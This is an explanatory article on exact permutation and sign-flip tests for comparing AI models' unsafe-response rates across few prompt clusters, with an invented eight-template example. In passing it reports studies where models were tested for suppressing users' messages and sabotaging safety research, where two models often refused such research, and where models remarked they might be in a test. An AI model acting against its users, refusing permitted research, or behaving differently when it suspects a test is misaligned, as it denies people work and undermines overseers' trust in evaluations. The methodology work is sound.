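# Exact permutation tests for safety evaluations with few models and few prompt clusters

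## Safety evaluations with few models and few prompt clusters

A permutation test is a statistical method for deciding whether a difference, such as one between two groups of patients, is larger than chance would produce. The analyst computes the difference, recomputes it for every rearrangement of the data that would be equally likely if only chance were at work, and counts how many rearrangements give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed the idea in the 1930s. If the rearrangements were equally likely, the test's error guarantee holds for samples of any size and requires neither normally distributed data nor a large-sample approximation.

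AI safety evaluations can need small-sample methods even when they collect hundreds of thousands of responses. Such an evaluation gives a language model prompts and records the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of responses that are unsafe. Many of the prompts are variations on a few templates, topics or scenarios. Prompts that share one of these form a prompt cluster, and a model's responses within a cluster tend to have the same outcome. An evaluation may have only a dozen clusters, and often has even fewer models.

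### How a few scenarios become thousands of responses

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) builds its prompts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark. A language model replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled slots, translated the resulting template, wrote two paraphrases of it, and filled each version with up to five sets of new words. With harmless and culturally adapted variants included, this gave 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, more than a thousand for each original request. The terrorism category contains five of the original requests, each with roughly 870 harmful variants, so a model's terrorism score averages about 4,000 responses to variations on five requests.

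On a second set of prompts, built from 500 other requests, Neuwinger and colleagues counted how many of each template's fills drew an unsafe answer. For one model, Apertus-70B, every fill did so in 5.8% of templates, compared with the 0.14% expected if fills succeeded independently. Templates on which only some fills worked produced 60% of that model's unsafe answers, so the choice of fill also mattered. Five prompts from one template therefore provide more information than one independent observation but less than five.

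Scenarios that simulate a whole workplace take more effort to write, and there are fewer of them. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. Each environment gave the model an opportunity to act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message. Three of the environments share a Slack assistant that picks out messages for a chief executive, and another three share a corporate email assistant, so the 11 environments cover only about six settings. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the number of essentially different environments as "a major bottleneck on the strength of the evidence".

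Another study from the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also used few models. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The researchers built each scenario from four parts: the aim of the research, the activity (such as generating training data), whether the research threatened to replace the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Another model then simulated the user and the computer tools. It could also rewind the conversation and try again, so one scenario could yield several branches.

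Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help. Refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research, and removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference. The research aim is therefore a natural prompt cluster for a study of refusals, and a hundred conversations about one aim carry much less information than a hundred about different aims. The branches are even less independent, because the simulating model often started a new one when the tested model had refused or had remarked that it might be in a test. In a typical two-model comparison from the same study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. How strongly we should expect that gap to hold for new research aims depends far more on how many aims the scenarios covered than on how many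 conversations the researchers ran.

Some arithmetic shows how little the extra prompts can buy. Suppose an evaluation draws $K$ clusters at random from a large pool and puts $n$ prompts from each to one model. The variance of the model's overall unsafe-response rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the rate between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of single responses within a cluster. More prompts per cluster shrink only the right-hand term. Take a model with an overall rate of 30%, whose rate varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 8 templates of 25 prompts, its 200 responses pin down the overall rate about as well as 36 independent responses would. With 1,000 prompts per template, its 8,000 responses are worth about 42. That is also the limit, however many prompts follow.

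### The score array and an invented data set

Suppose an evaluation tests $M$ models on $K$ clusters of prompts, with $n_k$ prompts in cluster $k$, and samples $R$ responses from each model to each prompt. Let $Y_{ikjr}$ equal 1 if model $i$'s $r$-th response to prompt $j$ of cluster $k$ is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation can have a million of these values and still have only $M = 4$ models and $K = 6$ clusters.

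The following data set is invented, and later sections reuse it. Models A and B each respond once to 25 prompts from each of 8 templates, so $M = 2$, $K = 8$, $n_k = 25$ and $R = 1$.

| Template | Only A unsafe | Only B unsafe | Difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | -1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | -2 |
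| Total | 34 | 16 | 18 |

On the other 150 prompts, the two models were both safe or both unsafe, so those prompts add nothing to the difference. The paired difference on a single prompt is $D_{kj} = Y_{Akj} - Y_{Bkj}$, which can be 1, 0 or -1. Summing over a template gives $D_k$, shown in the last column. Every template has 25 prompts, so using averages instead of sums would make no difference. The total of 18 over 200 prompts puts A's unsafe-response rate 9 percentage points above B's. The sample size behind that gap could be counted as 400 responses, 200 pairs of responses, 50 disagreements or 8 templates.

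Prompts in this array are nested in templates: each prompt belongs to one template, and prompt 3 of template 1 has no special connection with prompt 3 of template 2. Models and templates are crossed, because both models respond to every template. Crossing means that two kinds of effect meet in each score. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that model $i$ responds unsafely to a prompt from cluster $k$, one can write

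$$p_{ik} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_k + \gamma_{ik}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $\alpha_i$ is the model effect, and $\beta_k$ is the cluster effect that all models share. The model-by-cluster interaction, $\gamma_{ik}$, is the part of the score specific to model $i$ on cluster $k$.

Both cluster terms appear in real evaluations. In the safety benchmark *NESSiE* (2026), scores averaged over all the tested models were higher on templates written by a model than on templates that added a simple skill check, which is a shared effect, $\beta_k$. Neuwinger and colleagues' results for two sizes of one model family show the interaction clearly. Apertus-8B responded unsafely to 25.1% of the harmful misinformation prompts and 8.8% of the cybercrime prompts, while the figures for Apertus-70B were 11.6% and 24.9%, so which model is safer depends on the mix of topics.

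Subtracting B's score from A's on the same cluster leaves

$$p_{Ak} - p_{Bk} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ak} - \gamma_{Bk}).$$

The shared effect $\beta_k$ cancels because both models respond to the same prompts, which is the main advantage of pairing. The interaction remains, so clusters still matter in a paired comparison.

### What a test promises

The null hypothesis is the claim of no difference that the analyst tries to refute. Here it is that A and B are equally safe, in a sense that still needs to be defined. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 for the gap between A and B would mean that, under the null hypothesis, a gap at least that large occurs in 3 out of 100 evaluations.

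The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. If 1,000 evaluations each compare a model with a perfect copy of itself, an exact test that rejects when the p-value is 0.05 or less gives, on average, no more than 50 false alarms. Power is the probability that the test rejects when there is a real difference. If the copy is replaced with a less safe model and the test rejects, on average, in 400 of the 1,000 evaluations, its power against that difference is 40%. A small size alone doesn't make a test useful, because a rule that never rejects has a size of zero but can't detect any difference.

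### Exchangeability and sign symmetry

The guarantee about size depends on a symmetry in the data. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) define two versions of this symmetry in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a paper on brain imaging statistics. One is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the observations stays the same when they are reordered. The joint distribution covers the dependence between observations as well as each one's own distribution.

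An evaluation might have two templates with two prompts each, where a coin toss for each template decides whether the model responds unsafely to both prompts or to neither. With 1 for unsafe, the four responses in order are then 1111, 1100, 0011 or 0000, each with probability one quarter. The four responses are not exchangeable, because swapping the second and third turns 1100 into 1010, which the coins can never produce. The two templates are exchangeable, because swapping them whole turns 1100 into 0011, which is equally likely. The two responses within a template are also exchangeable even though they always agree, which is why Winkler and colleagues stress that exchangeability is weaker than independence. A later paper, *Multi-level block permutation*, uses the terms whole-block and within-block exchangeability for these two cases.

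The corresponding condition for paired differences is sign symmetry, which means that reversing the signs of any of the differences leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the invented data set, it would mean, among other things, that template 1 was as likely to give a difference of -6 as 6, whatever the sizes and signs of the other seven differences. Winkler and colleagues obtain this condition by assuming that the errors are independent and that each has a symmetric distribution.

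Sign symmetry requires more than an average difference of zero. Suppose A gives one fewer unsafe response than B on three quarters of templates and three more on the remaining quarter. The average difference is zero, but a difference of 3 is common while a difference of -3 never occurs.

### What "no difference" could mean

That lopsided example raises the question of which null hypothesis is being tested. Under the strict null hypothesis, which *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) traces to Fisher, the treatment has no effect on any unit. Donald Rubin later called a null hypothesis "sharp" if it determines what each unit's outcome would have been under the other treatment. Under the weak null hypothesis, the effects need only average to zero.

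Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, write the two side by side. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome of unit $i$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ its outcome without. The sharp null is $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every $i$. The weak null is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr) = 0.$$

When comparing models A and B, the sharp null is that both have the same probability of responding unsafely to every prompt. The average null is that they have the same mean score over a population of prompts, though they may differ on particular ones. (Sudijono and colleagues average only over the units in the experiment.) If one model is safer on misinformation and the other on cybercrime, as with the two Apertus models, the pair can satisfy the average null while badly violating the sharp null.

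The sharp null implies sign symmetry with little further assumption. If both models respond unsafely to a prompt with probability $q$, independently of each other, then the probability that only A is unsafe is $q(1-q)$, and so is the probability that only B is. A difference of 1 is therefore as likely as a difference of -1. The average null does not imply this symmetry, as the lopsided templates show.

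Sudijono and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes in randomized experiments, the guarantee of Fisher's test also holds under the weak null in three common balanced designs. Their proofs use the random assignment of treatments, and they give an example in which the guarantee fails for outcomes with more than two values. The proofs therefore don't cover an evaluation in which both models respond to every prompt, because nothing is assigned at random and template totals such as 6 and -2 are not yes-or-no outcomes.

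Rejecting the sharp null also establishes little. It shows only that the two models' probabilities differ on at least one prompt, which is almost always true of separately trained models. Neuwinger and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word. If that makes responses fully repeatable, every probability is 0 or 1, and a single prompt on which A and B differ refutes the sharp null without a statistical test. How the models would compare on untried prompts remains uncertain.

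*New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found wider margins of error for generalized accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, the 9-point gap between A and B was observed in one set of responses to 200 prompts, and generalizing it to other templates of this kind means relying on a sample of eight templates.

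The number of models needed also depends on the claim. If a safety team wants to know only whether model A is less safe than model B, it needs to test only those two. A claim about the kind of training that produced A concerns a population of models, so it requires several models from each kind of training. Even then, models from the same developer may not count as independent observations. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models from four companies, adding irrelevant material to the environments increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly changed it in Google's.

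## How label permutation and sign-flip tests produce exact p-values

### Fisher's test on Darwin's maize

The sign-flip test goes back to a maize experiment by Charles Darwin, who wanted to know whether cross-fertilised seed produces taller plants than self-fertilised seed. He grew 15 pairs, each with one plant of each kind in the same pot. Fisher reanalysed the heights in *The Design of Experiments* in 1935, subtracting the self-fertilised plant's height from the crossed plant's in each pair. Thirteen differences were positive and two were negative, and all 15 added up to 314 eighths of an inch, or about 2.6 inches per pair.

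Suppose the kind of seed makes no difference, and chance alone decided which plant got the better spot in the pot. Then each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, so the fifteen differences give $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ equally likely data sets. Fisher found 863 with a total of 314 or more, and by symmetry another 863 have a total of -314 or less. Together they make up 5.27% of the data sets, which is the two-sided p-value.

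Student's t-test, which assumes that the differences are normally distributed, gives 4.97% for the same data. The two results hardly differ, though they fall on opposite sides of the conventional 5% line. Fisher regarded the count as a check on the t-test, not a replacement for it.

In his lecture notes, *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, Pitman explains the logic in terms of labels. If the null hypothesis is true, the words "crossed" and "self-fertilised" have no more effect than tags tied to the plants, and swapping the tags within a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference. In a comparison of two models, the names A and B are the tags.

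### The sign-flip test on eight templates

The same steps work for any $K$ paired differences $D_1, \dots, D_K$.

1. Choose a statistic before seeing the data. The usual choice is the sum of the differences.
2. List the reference set, which contains all $2^K$ ways of giving each difference a plus or minus sign. The observed data are one of them.
3. Recompute the statistic for every member of the reference set.
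4. Take the share of members whose statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one.

For a two-sided test with the sum as the statistic, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\#\{s \in \{-1,1\}^K : |\sum_k s_k D_k| \ge |\sum_k D_k|\}}{2^K}.$$

In the invented data set, the differences between models A and B on the eight templates are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, -1 and -2, with a total of 18. The test flips whole templates because a model's responses within a template tend to go the same way. There are $2^8 = 256$ sign patterns, few enough to count by hand. Without their signs, the eight numbers add up to 24. If the numbers that get a minus sign add up to $V$, the total is $24 - 2V$, so a total of 18 or more requires $V \le 3$. One pattern has $V = 0$, two have $V = 1$, three have $V = 2$ and five have $V = 3$, which makes 11. The 11 opposite patterns have totals of -18 or less. The p-value is therefore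 $22/256 = 0.086$, and the 9-point gap between A and B is not significant at the 5% level. (A t-test on the eight differences gives 0.058.)

The choice of statistic can change the p-value a lot. Pitman also tested Darwin's maize by counting only the positive and negative signs, which gives a p-value of 0.0074 where Fisher got 0.053. The two negative differences are large, so they reduce the sum considerably but count as only two signs out of 15. On the eight templates, the sign count gives the larger p-value, $74/256 = 0.29$, because the two negative differences are small. Both statistics give an exact test if the analyst picks one in advance. An analyst who computes both and reports the smaller p-value has two chances to reject, so the guarantee no longer holds.

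### Label permutation tests

A sign-flip test requires paired data. If the two groups consist of separate units, the analyst shuffles the group labels among the units instead. Pitman developed this version in a series of papers. The first two appeared in 1937 and dealt with two independent samples and with correlation.

In a small example from his lecture notes, one sample has the values 1.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.2, and the other has 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.1. The statistic is the difference between the two means, here 1.125. The reference set contains all $\binom{9}{4} = 126$ ways to divide the nine numbers into a group of four and a group of five. The analyst recomputes the difference for each division. It is at least 1.125 in either direction for five of them, including the observed one, so the p-value is $5/126 = 0.040$.

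A two-sided p-value can also be defined as twice the smaller one-sided p-value. In Pitman's example, three of the 126 divisions put the smaller group at least as far below the larger one as observed, so doubling gives $6/126 = 0.048$. *Multiple testing* (2026), a set of notes on statistical tests, treats both definitions as valid. For sign flips, the two definitions always give the same p-value because the reference set contains the opposite of every pattern.

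Pitman (1938), in *Significance tests which may be applied to samples from any populations*, extended the method to experiments with several treatments. The experimenter sorts the individuals into batches and randomly assigns each treatment to one individual in each batch. The statistic is the share of within-batch variation explained by differences between treatments, and the reference set contains every reallocation of treatments within batches. An evaluation that runs several models on the same templates has this layout, with templates as batches and models as treatments. With two models, the test is the same as the sign-flip test on the sum.

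### Why the p-values are exact

Neither test requires knowing the distribution of the data. The proof is short, and Hemerik and Goeman (2014) give two versions of it in *Exact testing with random permutations*. They trace its main assumption to a 1952 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

Let $X$ be the data and $G$ the set of transformations, such as the 256 sign patterns. Let $T$ be a statistic for which larger values are more extreme, and write

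$$p(X) = \frac{\#\{g \in G : T(gX) \ge T(X)\}}{|G|}.$$

Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $g$ in $G$. This assumption is sign symmetry for sign flips and exchangeability for label permutations.

1. Draw a transformation $h$ from $G$ at random, independently of the data. Since $hX$ has the same distribution as $X$, the p-value $p(hX)$ has the same distribution as $p(X)$.
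2. The reference set of $hX$ contains $ghX$ for every $g$ in $G$. Because $G$ is a group, the products $gh$ run through all of $G$ exactly once, so $hX$ and $X$ have the same reference set.
3. This makes $T(hX)$ a random pick from a fixed list of $|G|$ numbers. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank in the list. At most a share $\alpha$ of the entries can have a p-value of $\alpha$ or less.

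It follows that $P(p(X) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for every $\alpha$, whatever the sample size.

Only step 2 uses the group property. A set of transformations is a group if applying any two in a row gives another member of the set and every member can be undone by a member. Sign-flip patterns form a group because applying two in a row gives another sign-flip pattern, and each pattern undoes itself.

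A set of permutations or sign flips that is not a group can give badly wrong p-values. Suppose an analyst compares eight differences only with the 70 patterns that reverse exactly four of them, reasoning that half the signs should change if there is no effect. This set is not a group, because reversing four differences and then a different four may reverse two, six or eight in total. If all eight differences have the same size and the test is one-sided, the observed sum is larger than all 70 others whenever at most one difference is negative, which gives a p-value of $1/71 = 0.014$. Under the null hypothesis this happens in 9 of 256 cases, or 3.5% of the time, which is 2.5 times as often as it should. Hemerik and Goeman report that several published studies made this kind of mistake with "balanced" permutations of group labels.

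*Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Intervals* (2024) describes a test that uses a fixed list of transformations that isn't a group. The test draws one random transformation $\hat{g}$ from the full group and compares the data with $g_j\hat{g}^{-1}(X)$ for each $g_j$ in the list.

### Ties

Template totals are whole numbers, so many sign patterns give the same sum. Of the 22 extreme patterns in the eight-template data, 10 have a total of exactly 18 or -18, and the p-value has to include them. An analyst who counted only the patterns with totals beyond ±18 would get $12/256 = 0.047$ and wrongly declare the gap significant.

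Ties also make the test conservative, meaning it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the stated level allows. With these eight sizes, a test at the 5% level rejects only when the total is at least 20 in either direction, which happens 4.7% of the time under the null hypothesis. Hoeffding's remedy was to decide borderline cases at random. Five per cent of 256 is 12.8, and 12 patterns lie beyond 18 in either direction, so the remaining 0.8 is shared among the 10 patterns tied at 18. When the total is 18 in either direction, the analyst would therefore reject with probability 0.08. The test then rejects a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time, but safety teams are unlikely to accept a method that can lead two analysts with the same data to opposite conclusions.

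### Random assignment and assumed symmetry

The proof assumes the symmetry, which an analyst can justify in two ways. The first, which Fisher used, is physical randomisation. If the experimenter tosses a coin for each pair to decide which plant gets which site, any advantage of a site is equally likely to favour either plant, whatever its cause. Fisher pointed out that a single toss for the whole greenhouse would not be enough, because all the crossed plants would then stand on the same side of their pots, and a draught from one direction could produce the entire difference.

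The other justification is to assume that the differences are a sample from a symmetric distribution. Pitman called this the "open" form of the test and the version based on chance labelling the "closed" form. Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve "randomization test" for tests based on actual random assignment and call all others "quasi-randomization tests". The arithmetic can be identical, but if the experimenter didn't randomise, someone may later discover a difference between the paired units that nobody had thought of.

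Zhang and Zhao illustrate the distinction with an Australian trial in which six hospital wards stopped their weekend health services one after another, in random order. Shuffling the order of the wards, which was the only thing the trial had randomised, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in mean length of stay. Shuffling the months in which patients arrived gave a p-value that rounds to 0.0000. The second test assumes that the months are interchangeable, which is false if some illnesses are seasonal.

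Darwin's maize experiment belongs to the second kind. Fisher called the lack of randomisation the one flaw in Darwin's procedure, and according to a later historical note, *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, the plants were not true pairs.

Comparisons between models also rest on assumed symmetry, because model identity is never randomly assigned. The sharp null hypothesis implies this symmetry if the models respond independently, but under the average null it is an extra assumption. An evaluator can randomise other things, such as which prompts come with a new safety instruction, and a test of that instruction's effect can then rely on the random assignment.

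### Random samples from the reference set

A computer can easily list every sign pattern for 20 clusters, since there are about a million. For 200 separate prompts there are about $10^{60}$, so software draws a random sample of $m$ patterns and counts the number $b$ that give a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

The obvious estimate of the p-value is $b/m$. It is unbiased, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that it usually causes too many false alarms. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, $b$ is essentially equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, so

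$$P(b/m \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}.$$

At the 5% level, 20 draws give a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, and 1,000 draws give 5.1%. The error is more serious when there are many tests. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws per gene, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. No correction for multiple testing could remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A safety evaluation that compares dozens of models on hundreds of categories of harm could have the same problem.

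Phipson and Smyth's solution is to add one to both numbers:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The extra one counts the observed data set, which belongs to the reference set and so must be in the sample too. With this rule, the test keeps its guarantee for any number of draws. Hemerik and Goeman found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof, which treats the random rearrangements as independent data sets drawn under the null hypothesis. The rearrangements are not independent, because they all come from one data set. Hemerik and Goeman used the group property to close the gap.

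The number of draws still affects the result. If two analysts each draw 1,000 sign patterns for the eight-template data, one might report a p-value of 0.077 and the other 0.095, when the exact value is 0.086. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) states that 100 to 5,000 draws are common and warns that using few draws reduces power as well as replicability.

Adding a few more draws can reduce power, as the title of *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) indicates. Suppose the exact p-value is 0.01 and the analyst tests at the 5% level. With 19 draws, the test rejects only if none of them is as extreme as the data, which has a probability of 83%. With 38 draws, the condition is the same, but the probability of meeting it falls to 68%. With 39 draws, the test also rejects if one draw is as extreme as the data, and the probability of rejection rises to 94%.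 For an evaluation with few clusters, the simplest solution is to list the whole reference set.

### Flipping single prompts and McNemar's test

If each model gives one safe or unsafe response per prompt, flipping signs prompt by prompt requires no sampling. Flipping a difference of zero has no effect, so the 150 prompts on which A and B agreed can be ignored. Pitman also discarded zeros because they give no evidence either way. The other 50 prompts each have a difference of 1 or -1. Under random flips, the number of these prompts on which only A is unsafe has the same distribution as the number of heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin.

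The observed number is 34, and the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{x=34}^{50}\binom{50}{x}2^{-50} = 0.015.$$

For binary scores, the prompt-level sign-flip test on the sum is the exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It treats the 50 disagreements as 50 independent coin tosses, and its p-value is less than a fifth of the 0.086 from flipping whole templates.

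Current software makes the prompt-level test the easy one to run. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing language models that takes a table with one row for each model's score on each item. Its paired permutation test flips the sign of each item's difference, using every sign pattern for up to 12 items and a random sample of patterns for more. The library also offers McNemar's test, which is exact for fewer than 25 disagreements and approximate otherwise. For the 50 disagreements between A and B, the approximate form gives a p-value of 0.016.

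The *evalci* library can account for clusters, but in a separate function that computes a confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. The examples on its PyPI page pass the comparison function two lists of scores and no cluster labels. If a user passes scores for 200 prompts, the test flips the sign of each prompt's difference separately. To flip whole templates, the user has to add up each model's unsafe responses by template and pass the two lists of eight totals. The function then lists all 256 sign patterns. Whole-number totals are safer than averages because floating-point rounding can break ties that should count toward the p-value.

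Chandrahas also used the library's label permutation test to compare nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Only each model's overall accuracy was public, so he reconstructed lists of right and wrong answers and shuffled the model labels among them. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The other five gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points, but all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. This p-value is 36 times $1/10{,}001$, the lowest that 10,000 random shuffles can give, so it probably reflects the number of shuffles more than the strength of the evidence.

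### A confidence interval from the same test

A p-value of 0.086 gives little information about how much less safe A might be. To get a confidence interval, the analyst repeats the test with different null hypotheses. Suppose the template differences are distributed symmetrically around an unknown shift $\delta$ that is the same for every template. The analyst subtracts each proposed value of $\delta$ from every difference and applies the sign-flip test to the results. The values of $\delta$ that the test does not reject form the interval.

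There is no need to try thousands of values. Take any non-empty set $S$ of templates and reverse the signs of $D_k - \delta$ for the templates in it. The sum changes by $-2\sum_{k \in S}(D_k - \delta)$, so the new sum is at least as large as the old one exactly when

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} D_k \le \delta.$$

The test result therefore depends only on where $\delta$ falls among the means of the subsets. Eight templates have 255 non-empty subsets, whose means divide the number line into 256 intervals. If the differences are continuous, each interval contains the true shift with probability $1/256$. Hartigan (1969) called numbers with this property "typical values". Atkins and Sherman (1992), in *Sets of typical subsamples*, proved that the means of a smaller collection of subsets also have this property if the collection meets a condition from group theory.

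Leaving out six intervals at each end keeps $244/256 = 95.3\%$ of the probability. The limits are the sixth-smallest and sixth-largest subset means. For the eight templates, the six smallest are -2, -1.5, -1, -0.67, -0.5 and -0.33, and the six largest are 6, 5.5, 5, 5, 5 and 4.67. The 95.3% interval runs from -0.33 to 4.67 unsafe responses per 25 prompts, so A's unsafe-response rate could be anywhere from 1.3 percentage points below B's to 18.7 points above it. With tied whole-number data, the coverage is at least 95.3%, provided the symmetry holds.

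Pitman calculated an interval of the same kind for the differences -94, -27, 4, 6, 19, 20, 23 and 24. His exact limits were -38.3 and 22, while the t-distribution gave -37.5 and 31.2. The lower limits nearly agree, but the value of -94 inflates the estimated spread and pushes the t-based upper limit well above the exact one.

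## Whether to flip prompts or whole clusters

For the eight-template data, flipping single prompts gave a p-value of 0.015, and flipping whole templates gave 0.086 on the same responses. The right choice depends on which effects cancel when we subtract one model's score from the other's, and on whether the conclusion is meant to cover templates outside the evaluation.

### What cancels and what stays

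The earlier equation for $p_{ik}$ described a model's rate on a whole cluster. For a single response by model $i$ to prompt $j$ of cluster $k$, it needs two more terms:

$$Y_{ikj} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_k + \gamma_{ik} + \eta_{kj} + \varepsilon_{ikj}.$$

The prompt effect $\eta_{kj}$ is the amount by which prompt $j$ is more or less provocative than the rest of its cluster, for both models alike. The noise term $\varepsilon_{ikj}$ contains everything else: the randomness of sampling a response, and any quirk of one model on one prompt. Subtracting B's score from A's leaves

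$$D_{kj} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ak} - \gamma_{Bk}) + (\varepsilon_{Akj} - \varepsilon_{Bkj}).$$

The prompt effect cancels along with the cluster effect, so one unusually provocative prompt adds nothing to the difference.

Call the three remaining brackets $\theta$, $g_k$ and $e_{kj}$. Here $\theta$ is the average gap over the population of clusters, so $g_k$ averages to zero. The interaction $g_k$ has no index $j$, because every prompt in the cluster shares it. If A has a weakness on template 1 that B lacks, it pushes up all 25 of that template's differences together. Two differences from the same cluster therefore have the correlation

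$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $g_k$ and $e_{kj}$.

Evaluators usually notice a different correlation, the one among a single model's scores. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, found that Apertus-70B often responded unsafely to every fill of a template, but one model's scores contain $\beta_k$ as well as $\gamma_{ik}$. Two nearly identical models could each give heavily clustered responses while $\rho$ stayed close to zero.

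For yes-or-no scores, the variance of a single difference is roughly the share of prompts on which the models disagree, which is 0.25 in the invented data. With that variance, $\rho = 0.1$ means that the gap between the models varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and $\rho = 0.01$ means a standard deviation of 5 points.

### Where flipping single prompts works

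Under the sharp null, every $g_k$ is zero, and so is $\rho$. The prompt-level test is then exact as long as the evaluator samples the responses independently, however similar the prompts are. The sharp null is realistic when A and B are supposed to be the same model, for instance when two companies host it.

The prompt-level test also holds up, approximately, under one version of the average null. Suppose the hypothesis is that A and B have the same average rate over exactly these 200 prompts. The prompts are fixed, and only the sampling of responses is random. The true variance of the total difference is then $\sum \text{Var}(D_{kj})$. Random flips give the total a variance of $\sum D_{kj}^2$, whose expected value is

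$$\sum \left[\text{Var}(D_{kj}) + \text{E}(D_{kj})^2\right].$$

This is at least as large as the true variance, so with many prompts the test rejects a true hypothesis of this kind no more than about 5% of the time. Interaction makes the test more conservative, because differences between the models on particular prompts increase the second term. Single prompts are therefore a defensible unit to flip for a claim about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

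### The variance ratio

The prompt-level test fails when the templates are a sample from a larger population and the claim is about that population. Suppose, as an extreme example, that on every template one model responds unsafely to all 25 prompts and the other to none, and a coin toss for each template decides which model is unsafe. The two models are then equally safe over the whole population of templates. In an evaluation with eight templates, each model is unsafe on exactly four with probability $70/256 = 27\%$. Otherwise, one model gives at least 125 unsafe responses and the other at most 75, and flipping single prompts gives a p-value below 0.001. The test therefore reports a difference between equally safe models in 73% of evaluations. Flipping whole templates rejects at the 5% level only when the same model is unsafe on all eight, which happens 0.8% of the time.

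Real interactions are weaker than this, and the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $\sigma^2 = \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2$ be the variance of one difference, and let each cluster have $n$ prompts. A cluster contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts, each with covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of its total is

$$\text{Var}\Bigl(\sum_j D_{kj}\Bigr) = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

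Flipping prompts separately removes the covariance between them, so under the average null the flipped totals have variance of about $n\sigma^2$. The true variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$.

With 50 prompts per cluster and $\rho = 0.1$, the total's variance is 5.9 times what the flips imply, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5.9} = 2.43$ times as large. A test at the 5% level rejects when the total is more than 1.96 implied standard deviations from zero, which is $1.96/2.43 = 0.81$ true standard deviations. If the total is normally distributed and the models are equally safe on average, the test rejects 42% of the time.

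The same calculation gives these false-alarm rates for a nominal 5% test:

| Prompts per cluster | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | 19% | 29% |
| 50 | 11% | 29% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 78% | 85% |

The bottom row is similar in scale to Neuwinger and colleagues' prompt set, where a correlation of 0.01 is enough to make the test wrong more than half the time. Writing more prompts per cluster makes the problem worse, and adding clusters does not change it because $K$ does not appear in the ratio.

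A similar ratio can be calculated for a single model's mean score. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), standard errors that allow for clusters averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones in three settings, which corresponds to variance ratios of roughly 2, 2.6 and 4.4. The ratio can be lower for differences between two models than for single scores, because $\beta_k$ cancels.

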